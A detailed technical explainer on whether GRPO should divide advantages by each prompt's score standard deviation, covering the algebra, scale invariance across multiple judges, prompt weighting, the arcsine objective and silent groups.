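# Per-prompt standard-deviation scaling in group-relative policy optimization (GRPO)

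## How GRPO turns scores into training updates

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method for training language models. The model answers each prompt several times, a judge scores the answers, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for training models to reason.

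Before the update, GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This puts scores from judges with different scales on a common scale, but it also changes how much each prompt influences training. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether to keep the division. The choice matters most when developers train one model against several judges at once, such as one for safety and one for helpfulness.

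### From answers to updates

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Reinforcement learning treats the model as a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a *prompt* (a question or request). Training repeatedly samples answers from the policy, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better answers more probable. The scores provide all the information for these adjustments, so the model doesn't need example answers to copy.

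The *judge* is whatever produces the scores. It may be an automatic checker that compares a final answer with the known solution, a safety classifier, a grader applying a rubric, or a reward model. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model as a language model with an extra output layer that returns one number for a whole answer. Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

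For a prompt x and G sampled answers y₁, y₂ and so on, the update in its plainest form is

(1/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer yᵢ, and ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction to move the parameters in to raise that probability. The multiplier Aᵢ is the *advantage*. The update makes the answer more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative, and a larger magnitude gives a stronger update. GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage. It also limits how far one update can move a token's probability ("clipping"), and the original version adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, but neither affects how the advantage is calculated.

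Suppose the multiplier were the raw score, and a judge gave every answer between 90 and 100 points. Every sampled answer, even a bad one, would get a strong upward push, and good answers would gain on bad ones only because their push was slightly stronger. With only a handful of samples, the result would depend heavily on which answers were drawn. The remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the score the policy normally earns on this prompt. With a baseline of 95, an answer that scores 92 gets a multiplier of −3 and becomes less likely.

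### The formula, worked for two groups

GRPO takes its baseline from the *group*, the G answers that the model gives to one prompt in one training step. If their scores are r₁, r₂ and so on, then

μ = (1/G) Σ rⱼ

σ = √[(1/G) Σ (rⱼ − μ)²]

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

The mean μ is the baseline, and σ is the group's standard deviation. Dividing by σ is called *per-prompt scaling* because σ is computed separately for each prompt's group.

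When a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standard deviation of a group's scores is σ = √(k(G − k))/G, where k is the number of right answers and G is the number of attempts (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). If the model attempts a maths problem eight times and gets one right, σ is √7/8, or about 0.331. If it gets four right, σ is √16/8, or 0.5.

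| | One of eight right | Four of eight right |
|---|---|---|
| Mean μ | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Group standard deviation σ | 0.331 | 0.5 |
| Right answer, after subtracting μ | +0.875 | +0.5 |
| Wrong answer, after subtracting μ | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| Right answer, after dividing by σ | +2.65 | +1 |
| Wrong answer, after dividing by σ | −0.38 | −1 |

The single right answer gets a push more than two and a half times as strong as each right answer in the evenly split group. The seven wrong answers share an equal push in the opposite direction, so the group's advantages add up to zero, as they do in every group. The root mean square of a group's advantages, its *advantage size*, is 1 whenever the scores are not all equal. In the group with one success, for example, the squared advantages are 7 for the right answer and 1/7 for each of the seven wrong ones, which add up to 8 and average 1.

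If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing from such a *silent group* on that step. Silent groups are common enough that the training software described in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation logs their share of each batch.

In practice, people usually add a small constant ε to σ to avoid dividing zero by zero. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) uses σ + ε in the denominator. The code in NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* sets ε to one millionth and skips the division when σ is exactly zero. An ε of one millionth is negligible next to a σ of 0.331; it matters only for groups whose scores agree to several decimal places. Some software divides by G − 1 instead of G when computing σ, which would turn +2.65 and −0.38 into about +2.47 and −0.35. The change is the same 6 percent for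 every group of eight, so it doesn't affect how prompts compare with one another.

### What the group replaced

When GRPO appeared, the usual method for this kind of training was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which gets its baseline from a *value model*. This additional network predicts an answer's final score from the prompt and the part of the answer written so far. Shao and colleagues objected that the value model is typically about as large as the policy, which adds heavily to the memory and computation that training needs. They also argued that it is hard to train a value model to be accurate at every token, because the reward model usually scores only the last token of an answer.

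Averaging the scores of several answers to the same question avoids both problems but requires more sampling. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. It also remarks that comparing answers within a group suits reward models, because these models learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. This supports using the group mean as a baseline, but the passage that introduces the formula does not separately justify dividing by σ.

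Value models may come back into use. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) points out that a group baseline does not show which part of a long answer earned the score, and that training has to wait for the slowest answer in each group. The paper's value model received information that the policy did not have, such as the solved grid of a Sudoku or the other answers in the group with their scores. On all three tasks where the two were compared, a small model reached a higher reward when trained with this value model than with the group mean. The paper criticizes the baseline, but sets aside division by the standard deviation as a stability detail.

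Dividing advantages by a standard deviation was already common before GRPO. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a large experimental study by Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues, describes subtracting the mean advantage in each minibatch of training data and dividing by the standard deviation. It lists this among the steps that many implementations perform but publications do not always mention. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that very large advantages make updates too aggressive and very small ones make them vanish, so bringing advantages to a standard size often helps, although the operation has no exact theoretical justification.

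GRPO changed which scores are used to compute the divisor. If the two groups of eight above are put into one batch, all sixteen centred scores are divided by their common standard deviation, about 0.424. The lone right answer then gets +2.06, and each right answer in the evenly split group gets +1.18. The ratio between them is 1.75 to 1, the same as before division (0.875 to 0.5), because a shared divisor scales every score equally, like a change in the learning rate. Under per-prompt scaling, the ratio becomes 2.65 to 1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pointed out this difference and proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation (*centring only*).

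### Why subtracting the mean is little disputed

Bay and Yearick write that the mean subtraction "needs little controversy". Subtracting a fixed baseline b from every score can make the update less noisy without changing its average direction. The subtraction adds −b Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x) to the average update, where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Since π ∇ log π equals ∇π, the sum is the gradient of the total probability of all answers. That total is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

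The baseline b must not depend on the answer being evaluated, but the group mean does, because it includes that answer's own score. The *leave-one-out* baseline avoids this by using the average score of the other G − 1 answers. *Back to Basics* (2024), by Arash Ahmadian and colleagues, applied this estimator to language models and credits it to 2019 work by Kool and colleagues.

The two baselines turn out to be almost the same thing. Write bᵢ for the average of the other answers' scores. The total score of the group is rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ, so the mean is μ = [rᵢ + (G − 1)bᵢ]/G, and subtracting this from rᵢ gives

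rᵢ − μ = ((G − 1)/G) (rᵢ − bᵢ)

In the group with one success, the seven other answers all scored 0, so the right answer's leave-one-out advantage is 1, and 7/8 of that is the +0.875 in the table. For a wrong answer, the other seven scores average 1/7, so its leave-one-out advantage is −1/7, and 7/8 of that is −0.125. With a fixed group size, the factor (G − 1)/G is the same for every answer and prompt, so a slightly higher learning rate cancels it.

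The algebra that justifies subtracting a number from the scores does not justify dividing them by σ. The division multiplies each prompt's whole update by 1/σ, which differs from prompt to prompt.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the group mean is an unbiased baseline across all groups but a biased one across the groups that produce an update. Those are the groups with both right and wrong answers. If the model solves a prompt 5 percent of the time, a right answer scores 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 above expectation. But in any group of eight that contains a right answer, the mean is at least 0.125, so the centred score is at most 0.875. Right answers to hard prompts therefore get too little credit, and for the same reason wrong answers to easy prompts are penalized too little. The paper also finds that dividing by σ does not remove this bias.

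*CoRPO* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that the group mean only shows how an answer compares with the others sampled for the same prompt, regardless of whether the answer is good. If a judge awards partial credit, a wrong answer that scores 0.3 in a group averaging 0.1 has a positive advantage, and training makes it more likely. Both objections seem arithmetically sound to me, but they concern what to subtract from the score, so they apply with or without division by σ.

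### Routed and summed judges

So far, one judge has scored every answer. Developers who want a model to be both helpful and safe usually need more than one judge, which they commonly arrange in one of two ways.

With *routed judges*, each prompt goes to a single judge according to its category. For example, a helpfulness reward model scores answers about how to get red wine out of a carpet, and a safety classifier scores answers about which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. With *summed judges*, several judges score every answer and the training program adds up their scores. An answer to a request for a lasagne recipe for a guest with a nut allergy might get one score for recipe quality and another for whether it avoids nuts.

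*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes both arrangements. For general requests, DeepSeek assigned each prompt to a safety or helpfulness dataset and scored the answers with the matching reward model. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers and the safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. For reasoning problems, it summed an accuracy score and a format score with equal weight. The format score rewarded putting the reasoning inside the required tags. The arrangements can also overlap, as DeepSeek added a score for keeping to one language to both the reasoning and general data.

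Dividing by σ has a different effect in each case. Under routing, all the scores in a group come from the same judge, so σ measures the spread of that judge's scores on that prompt. After the division, the group's advantages have a standard deviation of 1 whether the scores came from the helpfulness model or the safety classifier, even if the two judges use different units.

When the judges' scores are summed, σ is the standard deviation of the total. Dividing by it rescales the whole sum but doesn't change the balance between the judges. If the recipe score runs from 0 to 10 and the nut score is 0 or 1, the recipe score dominates the total as much after the division as before. The division can also lose information. *GDPO* (2026) illustrates this with groups of two answers and two yes-or-no judges. If one answer satisfies neither judge, the other gets an advantage of +1 whether it satisfies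 one judge or both.

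## How the division removes differences in scale between judges

When prompts are routed to different judges, one training batch may mix a safety classifier's probabilities, a rubric grader's marks out of 100 and unbounded reward-model scores. Dividing by each prompt's σ keeps these differences in unit from affecting the advantages.

### Two lines of algebra

Replace every score r in a group by a·r + b, where a is positive. The mean becomes aμ + b. The standard deviation becomes aσ, because adding b shifts all the scores together without spreading them. The new advantage is

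A′ᵢ = [(a·rᵢ + b) − (aμ + b)] / (aσ)

= a(rᵢ − μ) / (aσ) = (rᵢ − μ) / σ = Aᵢ

The subtraction removes b and the division removes a. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves the same property for scores normalized separately for each judge. *SetGRPO* (2026) reports that four such rescalings produced no systematic change in the training coefficients in a numerical check on stored groups of answers.

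The table shows four answers on three scales. The reward-model scores are the 0-to-1 scores multiplied by 8, minus 5.

| | Scored 0 to 1 | Scored 0 to 100 | Reward model | Advantage on all three scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.15 | 15 | −3.8 | −1.4 |
| Second answer | 0.45 | 45 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| Third answer | 0.55 | 55 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| Fourth answer | 0.85 | 85 | +1.8 | +1.4 |
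| Mean μ | 0.5 | 50 | −1 | |
| Group standard deviation σ | 0.25 | 25 | 2 | |

With centring only, the fourth answer would get +0.35, +35 or +2.8, depending on the scale.

### Routed judges without the division

Suppose a safety classifier scores half the prompts in a batch and a helpfulness reward model scores the other half. Their groups typically have the standard deviations in the table, 0.25 and 2. With centring only, a group's advantage size equals its σ, so a helpfulness group gets eight times the weight of a safety group. Helpfulness groups supply 2/(2 + 0.25), or 89 percent, of the batch's total advantage size. If helpfulness scores were out of 100 instead, that share would be 99 percent. Changing the learning rate would not correct the imbalance, because it multiplies both parts of the update equally. Under per-prompt scaling, each judge supplies half the total, as long as both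 have the same number of groups with zero advantage.

*OneThinker* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *GoLongRL* (Lv, Mei and colleagues, 2026) both raise this objection to centring only. Lv and colleagues trained models on nine long-document tasks, each with its own scoring function, and computed the mean absolute advantage for each task. Its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation across tasks divided by the mean) was 0.54 with centring only and 0.34 with per-prompt scaling.

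Scores can differ widely in spread even when they share a range. Several of these scoring functions, including exact match and the summary metric ROUGE-L, run from 0 to 1, but if all of a model's summaries score between 0.25 and 0.35, their σ is far smaller than that of a mixture of zeros and ones. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) describes normalizing scores across tasks as good practice and suggests rescaling them by their bounds where those are known. That would not change the difference in σ here, because the bounds are already the same.

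Per-prompt scaling did not bring the variation down to zero either. It gives every non-silent group the same advantage size, so the remaining differences must come almost entirely from silent groups and from the shape of the scores. Shape matters because two groups can have the same advantage size but very different individual advantages. If seven of eight scores are equal and one is lower, the low score gets an advantage of −2.65, the negative of what the lone right answer got in the earlier example. Eight evenly spaced scores give advantages from −1.53 to +1.53. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) object to the division for this reason in *Distributional Reward Calibration and Budget-Neutral Credit Assignment for Multimodal RLVR*. They propose using only the rank of each answer, which also discards the gaps between scores within a group.

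Equal advantages can still produce unequal gradients, because the gradient also depends on ∇ log π. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) reports squared gradient norms up to 15 times larger for coding than for a set of maths problems, and up to 33 times larger for arithmetic than for other maths tasks. Differences in score scale could explain part of such gaps, but using a common scale would probably not remove them completely.

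### Priorities that cancel

The division also cancels a multiplier that developers apply on purpose to make one judge count for more. Suppose they consider safety five times as important as helpfulness and multiply the safety judge's scores by five on its own prompts (a = 5, b = 0). In the table's first column, σ would rise from 0.25 to 1.25, and the advantages would still be −1.4, −0.2, +0.2 and +1.4. With centring only, the same multiplication would make the safety part of the update five times as large.

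Because per-prompt scaling removes differences in scale between judges, developers have to set priorities another way. They can either multiply the advantages by a weight after the division or change the number of prompts for each task. *Two is better than one* (2026) takes the first approach with two judges that score the same answers. Lv and colleagues drew prompts uniformly from their dataset, so each task's weight followed its share of the data, which was 34.4 percent for exact-match questions and 0.5 percent for summaries. A weight of five makes the model learn five times as much from the same few sampled answers, including any unrepresentative ones. Using five times as many safety prompts instead gives more varied evidence but requires five times as much sampling.

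*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested the cancellation with a coefficient meant to keep a secondary score small. A language model attempted household tasks in a text-based simulator, earning 10 points for success and none for failure. It also earned a small score, multiplied by the coefficient, when its predictions of what it would observe next improved. In groups where every attempt failed, the prediction score accounted for most of the differences in reward between attempts, so σ was nearly proportional to the coefficient and dividing by σ cancelled it.

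Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The advantages in all-fail groups reached about 7 to 9 in every run, with no trend. (Wang's software pools the scores from every step of a group's attempts, so advantages can be larger than in a group of four single scores.) All three runs ended with success rates of 1 percent or less, as the model drifted towards situations that were easy to predict. When Wang removed only the division, success reached 51.6 percent, compared with 49.5 percent for ordinary GRPO without the prediction score. Each figure comes from one run, so these two rates are effectively equal, but both are clearly higher than 1 percent.

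### Disasters and trifles

Per-prompt scaling also erases the difference between a group with one disastrous answer and a group with trivial differences. Suppose a safety judge deducts points for harm. In one group of eight, seven answers lose nothing and the eighth loses 100 points for working instructions for making a poisonous gas. In another group, the eighth answer loses one point for leaving out a routine warning. If the deduction is D, the mean is −D/8 and the standard deviation is √7·D/8, so the eighth answer gets

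(−D + D/8) / (√7·D/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65

The deduction cancels, so both answers get the same advantage. For a group of G answers, Chen and colleagues give the limit on an advantage's magnitude as √(G − 1), which an answer reaches when all the others tie. In a group of eight, therefore, no answer can get an advantage below −2.65, however bad it is.

The division still preserves the relative sizes of score differences within a group. If the two faulty answers were in a group with six faultless ones, the dangerous answer would get −2.65 and the one without the warning +0.35, slightly less than the +0.38 for each faultless answer.

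Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case without a safety judge in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. They trained models to recommend films, using replies to requests on Reddit. One of their scoring rules gave each recommended title a score equal to the fraction of repliers who had named it. If only one list in a group scores at a given position, dividing by the standard deviation gives that list the same advantage there whether one of 40 repliers named the title or all 40 did.

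In practice the effect was less serious than the example suggests. In three pairs of runs on a model with 2 billion parameters, the fractional score did about as well as a 0-or-1 score, with a difference in recall of −0.08 points (confidence interval −0.45 to +0.29). Per-prompt scaling helped with both scores. A run with the fractional score on another model diverged after about 850 steps, but it lacked the controls on list length that the successful runs had, so the division may not be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues call the forty-to-one case a worst case. They prefer 0-or-1 scores because σ then varies by a factor of at most 1.51 across groups of eight that contain both scores.

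### Is the scale of a score arbitrary?

Whether the invariance is an advantage depends on whether the size of a score carries information. For reward models trained on comparisons, it carries little that transfers from one model to another. These models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

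In a Bradley-Terry reward model, a score gap of 1 corresponds to a 73 percent chance that the higher-scored response is preferred, and a gap of 2 to an 88 percent chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that only the gap matters, so adding a constant to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Subtracting the group mean already removes it, so it is not a reason to divide by σ as well.

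The unit is less arbitrary than the constant, since doubling every score would change the predicted probabilities. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula from a more general model by assuming, among other things, a logistic distribution with a scale of 1, which fixes the unit. But the unit measures how predictably people choose, not how much is at stake. For example, nearly all annotators may prefer a tidy answer to a garbled one but disagree about an answer with a subtle error in a drug dose. If a model already ranks every training pair correctly, stretching its scores always improves the fit, so their final spread also depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores.

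Comparing raw scores from two reward models is therefore risky. *DARC* (2026), which combines several reward models to choose among finished answers, normalizes each model's scores per prompt because their scales and offsets may differ. Ichihara and colleagues likewise recommend their method of normalizing each judge's scores separately when a reward model's scale is unclear.

This argument does not fully justify GRPO's formula, however. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores changes nothing, but rescaling them does, because a gap of 1 is supposed to mean a 73 percent chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, whatever the prompt. Arbitrary units would therefore justify one divisor per judge. Dividing by each prompt's own σ also removes differences in spread between prompts scored by the same judge. A reward model might be so badly calibrated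 across topics that these differences are worthless, but that would need to be shown for the model in question.

The premise fails when people design a score so that its size reflects severity. The 100-point deduction for the poisonous gas is an example. In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) blame the division for weakening safety training in a driving planner whose scores put safety first. A probability of harm also has a meaning outside the model, so a rise from 1 to 2 percent is usually less alarming than one from 5 to 95 percent.

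DeepSeek-R1 was trained with a helpfulness judge that learned from comparisons and a safety judge that learned from safe-or-unsafe labels. There is a good case for discarding the scale of the helpfulness judge's scores. The case is considerably weaker for the safety judge, because scores learned from safe-or-unsafe labels can often be read as probabilities or converted into them.

### Where the invariance breaks

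The algebra applies only to changes of the form a·r + b made to the whole score. If several judges' scores are added first, rescaling one judge's scores changes that judge's weight in the total and therefore alters the advantages.

Nonlinear transformations of the scores can also change the advantages, even when they preserve the ranking. Suppose a classifier gives four answers probabilities of being safe of 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999. With these probabilities as scores, the second answer's advantage is +0.26. If the software uses the classifier's log-odds instead, the scores become 0, 2.20, 4.60 and 6.91, and the same answer's advantage is −0.47. Training would therefore make that answer more likely with probabilities and less likely with log-odds. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation has the same problem, because the advantage's sign depends on which side of the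 mean the answer falls.

The last exception comes from the small constant ε that software adds to σ. With it, the rescaled advantage is

a(rᵢ − μ) / (aσ + ε) = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε/a)

Multiplying the scores by a therefore has the same effect as dividing ε by a. The value of ε determines how small σ must be for this to matter. Li and colleagues use 0.0001, while NVIDIA's code uses 0.000001. Suppose a safety classifier rates all the answers to a prompt as harmless, and its probabilities of harm have a σ of 0.00001. The group's advantage size, σ/(σ + ε), is 0.09 with the larger ε and 0.91 with the smaller one. If the classifier reported percentages instead of fractions, σ would be 0.001, and the advantage size with the larger ε would rise from 0.09 to 0.91, making the update for this group ten times as strong.

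## How the division gives more weight to low-variance prompts

When one judge scores the answers to every prompt, the division has no differences in unit to remove. It still changes how much each prompt counts, and prompts whose answers get nearly equal scores gain the most weight. For right-or-wrong scores, simple algebra gives the exact size of this effect.

### The update from one group

If k of the G answers are right, the mean score is μ = k/G. Since 0 and 1 are their own squares, the mean of the squared scores is also μ, so the variance is μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ) and the standard deviation is σ = √(k(G − k))/G. The centred scores are 1 − μ for a right answer and −μ for a wrong one. Dividing them by σ gives advantages of √((G − k)/k) and −√(k/(G − k)). *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) derives the same expressions.

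Let s₊ be the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the group's right answers, and s₋ the average over its wrong answers. All the right answers have the same advantage, so together they contribute

(k/G) · √((G − k)/k) · s₊ = σ s₊

to the update. The wrong answers contribute −σ s₋ by the same cancellation, which gives

update with per-prompt scaling = σ (s₊ − s₋)

With centring only, the right answers contribute (k/G)(1 − μ) s₊, which is σ² s₊, and the wrong answers contribute −σ² s₋:

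update with centring only = σ² (s₊ − s₋)

Both updates point along s₊ − s₋, the *contrast* between right and wrong answers, and differ only in how much weight they give it. Bay and Yearick prove the first formula for groups of any finite size and models with any number of parameters, and call it the group-standard-deviation identity. Both updates had already appeared in this form in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025), which credits the GRPO version to earlier work by Deng and colleagues. *DisCO* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the large-group version of the weight still applies under GRPO's clipping, because the advantage multiplies whatever movement clipping allows.

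For groups of eight, the weights are:

| Right answers out of eight | With the division (σ) | Centring only (σ²) | With the division, relative to an even split | Centring only, relative to an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.331 | 0.109 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.433 | 0.188 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.484 | 0.234 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

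### More weight, but not the most weight

Liu and colleagues object that the division gives questions with a low σ "higher weights during policy updates", and call this a question-level difficulty bias. They are right if the comparison is with centring only, since the division multiplies the weight of a group with one right answer in eight by 3.02 and that of an evenly split group by 2. As the table shows, the evenly split group has the largest weight under both methods. The division only narrows the gap, raising the one-in-eight group's weight from 0.44 to 0.66 of the evenly split group's.

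The size of individual advantages can also mislead, because a group with one large advantage can have a smaller total upward push than a balanced group. *Cord* (2026) points out that a lone minority answer gets an advantage that grows roughly as √G, while advantages in a balanced group stay near 1. In a group of eight, a lone right answer gets +2.65, so the total upward push is 2.65/8, or 0.33. Four right answers get +1 each, for a total of 4/8, or 0.5.

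With right-or-wrong scores, σ also has a minimum. A group whose scores are not all the same has at least one right and one wrong answer, so its σ is at least √(G − 1)/G. In groups of eight, the division therefore raises a group's weight relative to an even split by at most a factor of 0.66/0.44, or about 1.5, which is the gain for a group with one right answer. In a group of 64, the size DeepSeek used when it introduced GRPO, one right answer gives a σ of 0.124. That group has 25 percent of an even split's weight with the division and 6 percent without it, a fourfold gain. Scores on a continuous scale have no such minimum.

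The length of the update depends on the length of the contrast as well as on the weight. In a group with one right answer, s₊ is the gradient of that single answer, whereas in an evenly split group of eight it is the average of four. Suppose the gradients of individual answers scatter independently around the average for their kind, with variance v. The scatter adds v/k + v/(G − k), which equals v/(Gσ²), to the expected squared length of the contrast. After the contrast is multiplied by σ, the scatter contributes v/G to the update's expected squared length, whatever k is. With the division, then, every group with both right and wrong answers adds the same amount of sampling noise, and only the contribution from the consistent part of the contrast shrinks as σ falls. With centring only, the noise shrinks as well, to σ²v/G. If noise makes up most of the update, the division lets a one-in-eight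 group move the parameters nearly as far as an even split does, though less of the movement is useful.

### What training maximizes when groups are large

Let p be the probability that the policy answers a prompt correctly. As the group grows, k/G approaches p, σ approaches √(p(1 − p)), and s₊ and s₋ approach their expected values. Comparing each method's update with ∇p, the direction that raises p fastest, shows what that method maximizes.

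The probability p is the sum of π(y | x) over the right answers. Its gradient is the sum of π ∇ log π over those answers, which equals p·s₊. Over all answers, right and wrong, the same sum is zero, as in the argument for subtracting a baseline, so p·s₊ + (1 − p)·s₋ = 0. Solving for s₋ gives s₊ − s₋ = s₊/(1 − p), and therefore

∇p = p(1 − p)(s₊ − s₋)

The right-hand side is the centring-only update. Across many prompts, centring only thus maximizes the sum of p, the expected number of prompts answered correctly. With the division, the weight is the square root of p(1 − p), so the update is

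√(p(1 − p)) (s₊ − s₋) = ∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p)

because the derivative of 2 arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). GRPO with the division maximizes the sum of 2 arcsin √p. Thrampoulidis and colleagues established this reading, on the conditions that groups are large, that the answers come from the current policy, and that clipping and the penalty for drifting from a reference model play no part. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reached the same result independently.

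Under this objective, a small rise in the success rate p has weight 1/√(p(1 − p)). The weight is 2 for a prompt that the model solves half the time and 4.6 for one that it solves 5 or 95 percent of the time. Raising the success rate from 5 to 10 percent adds 0.19 to the objective, while raising it from 50 to 55 percent adds 0.10. Going from 90 to 95 percent also adds 0.19, so the division gives the same extra weight to prompts the model almost always solves as to those it almost never solves. With centring alone, all three improvements count the same.

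Papers give two formulas for this weighting that can look contradictory but describe the same update. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) lists GRPO's weight as 1/√(p(1 − p)), which multiplies ∇p and grows without limit on very hard and very easy prompts. *MCPO* (2026) gives it as √(p(1 − p)), which multiplies the contrast, peaks at p = 0.5, and falls to zero at both ends. The two are equivalent because ∇p is p(1 − p) times the contrast.

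*DisCO* concludes from the √(p(1 − p)) form that GRPO neglects very hard and very easy questions, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues conclude. By that standard, centring without dividing should be worse, because at p = 0.1 its weight on the contrast is 36 percent of its peak, compared with 60 percent with the division. *DisCO* nevertheless says that removing the division mitigates the imbalance. The centring-only weight does vary less in absolute terms, from 0 to 0.25 instead of 0 to 0.5, but a higher learning rate would undo that difference and leave the ratio between prompts unchanged. *DisCO*'s own remedy is to drop the weight altogether, so that the contrast counts equally for every prompt. In the plain update, this amounts to dividing by σ² instead of σ.

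Statisticians have long used the arcsine transform to even out sampling noise. An estimate of the success rate p from a fixed number of attempts is noisiest near 50 percent, but after the transform the noise is about the same at every success rate. The objective therefore weights an improvement roughly by how easily a fixed number of attempts would detect it. Whether that makes training more stable is an open question, as Thrampoulidis and colleagues acknowledge for the related objectives they study.

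Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any such transform to p itself. With a single prompt, every increasing function of p has the same maximum. With many prompts and a sufficiently flexible model, the best outcome under either objective is to answer everything correctly. They compare the choice of objective to the choice between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the better one depends on the task. But their argument about the shared maximum doesn't cover a model that trains for a limited number of steps or can't solve everything at once. Such a model has to improve on some prompts before or instead of others, so the two objectives can lead to different models.

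### Silent groups

If the G attempts are independent, all of them are right with probability p^G and all wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that a group is silent is therefore

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If each response to a prompt is independently correct with probability p, the chance that a group of eight is all correct or all incorrect is under 1 percent when p is 0.5, 43 percent when p is 0.1, and 66 percent when p is 0.05.

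Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 competition and textbook problems that includes how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. They calculated that 44 percent of prompts would produce a silent group at a group size of eight, compared with 59 percent at four and 17 percent at 64. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43 percent.

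The model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0 percent of the problems and succeeded in all 64 on another 7.2 percent. Some of these problems would eventually yield a group with both right and wrong answers, since a model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 53 percent chance of failing 64 times in a row. Bay and Yearick therefore go too far in treating these problems as giving no training signal at any group size.

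Silent groups have zero advantages with or without the division, so they don't favour either method, but they do waste samples. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards them and samples more prompts until the batch is full. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) shows that this only rescales the expected update, because the discarded groups contributed nothing to it. In the paper's runs on two maths models, refilling the batch took 2.4 and 2.9 times as many sampled answers as ordinary GRPO for the same number of updates.

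A group whose advantages are all zero can also still change the model if training includes the penalty for drifting from a reference model, because that penalty is then the only term left. Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Its outputs quickly shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because short answers incur a smaller penalty. In an ordinary batch, mixed groups from other prompts would usually hide this effect.

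### The effect in groups of eight

The weight 1/√(p(1 − p)) grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, but the weight in a finite group is bounded. At a success rate of 5 percent, two thirds of groups of eight have the same reward for every answer, so their advantages are all zero. Of the remaining groups, 83 percent contain exactly one right answer and so have a σ of 0.331, the smallest nonzero value possible for a group of eight.

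Replacing σ with its average over the possible values of k, counting silent groups as zero, gives the expected update at a finite group size. The marginal weight on p is that average divided by p(1 − p). With centring only, the same calculation with σ² gives (G − 1)/G for every p, so the weighting is flat at any group size. The table shows the marginal weight with the division, relative to that of a prompt with a 50 percent success rate.

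| Success rate | Silent groups of eight | Relative weight, groups of eight | Relative weight, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 1.33 | 2.29 |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 1.41 | 5.03 |

At G = 8, the relative weight never exceeds 1.43, however close the prompt's success rate is to 0 or 100 percent. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 50 percent success rate needs 11 answers to get 95 percent of the large-group update, while one with a 5 percent success rate needs 69. With eight answers, the first prompt gets 93 percent of the large-group update and the second gets 54 percent.

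Dividing by σ makes the update a biased estimate of ∇p. *Cord* leaves out the division partly because σ depends on the score of the answer it rescales, which breaks the usual proof that the update is correct on average. But Davis and Recht prove that the division replaces p with a related objective. At every group size, the divided update averaged over groups is exactly the gradient of an increasing function of p, which they give explicitly. This function approaches the arcsine form as groups grow, and moves back towards p itself if the constant ε added to σ is large.

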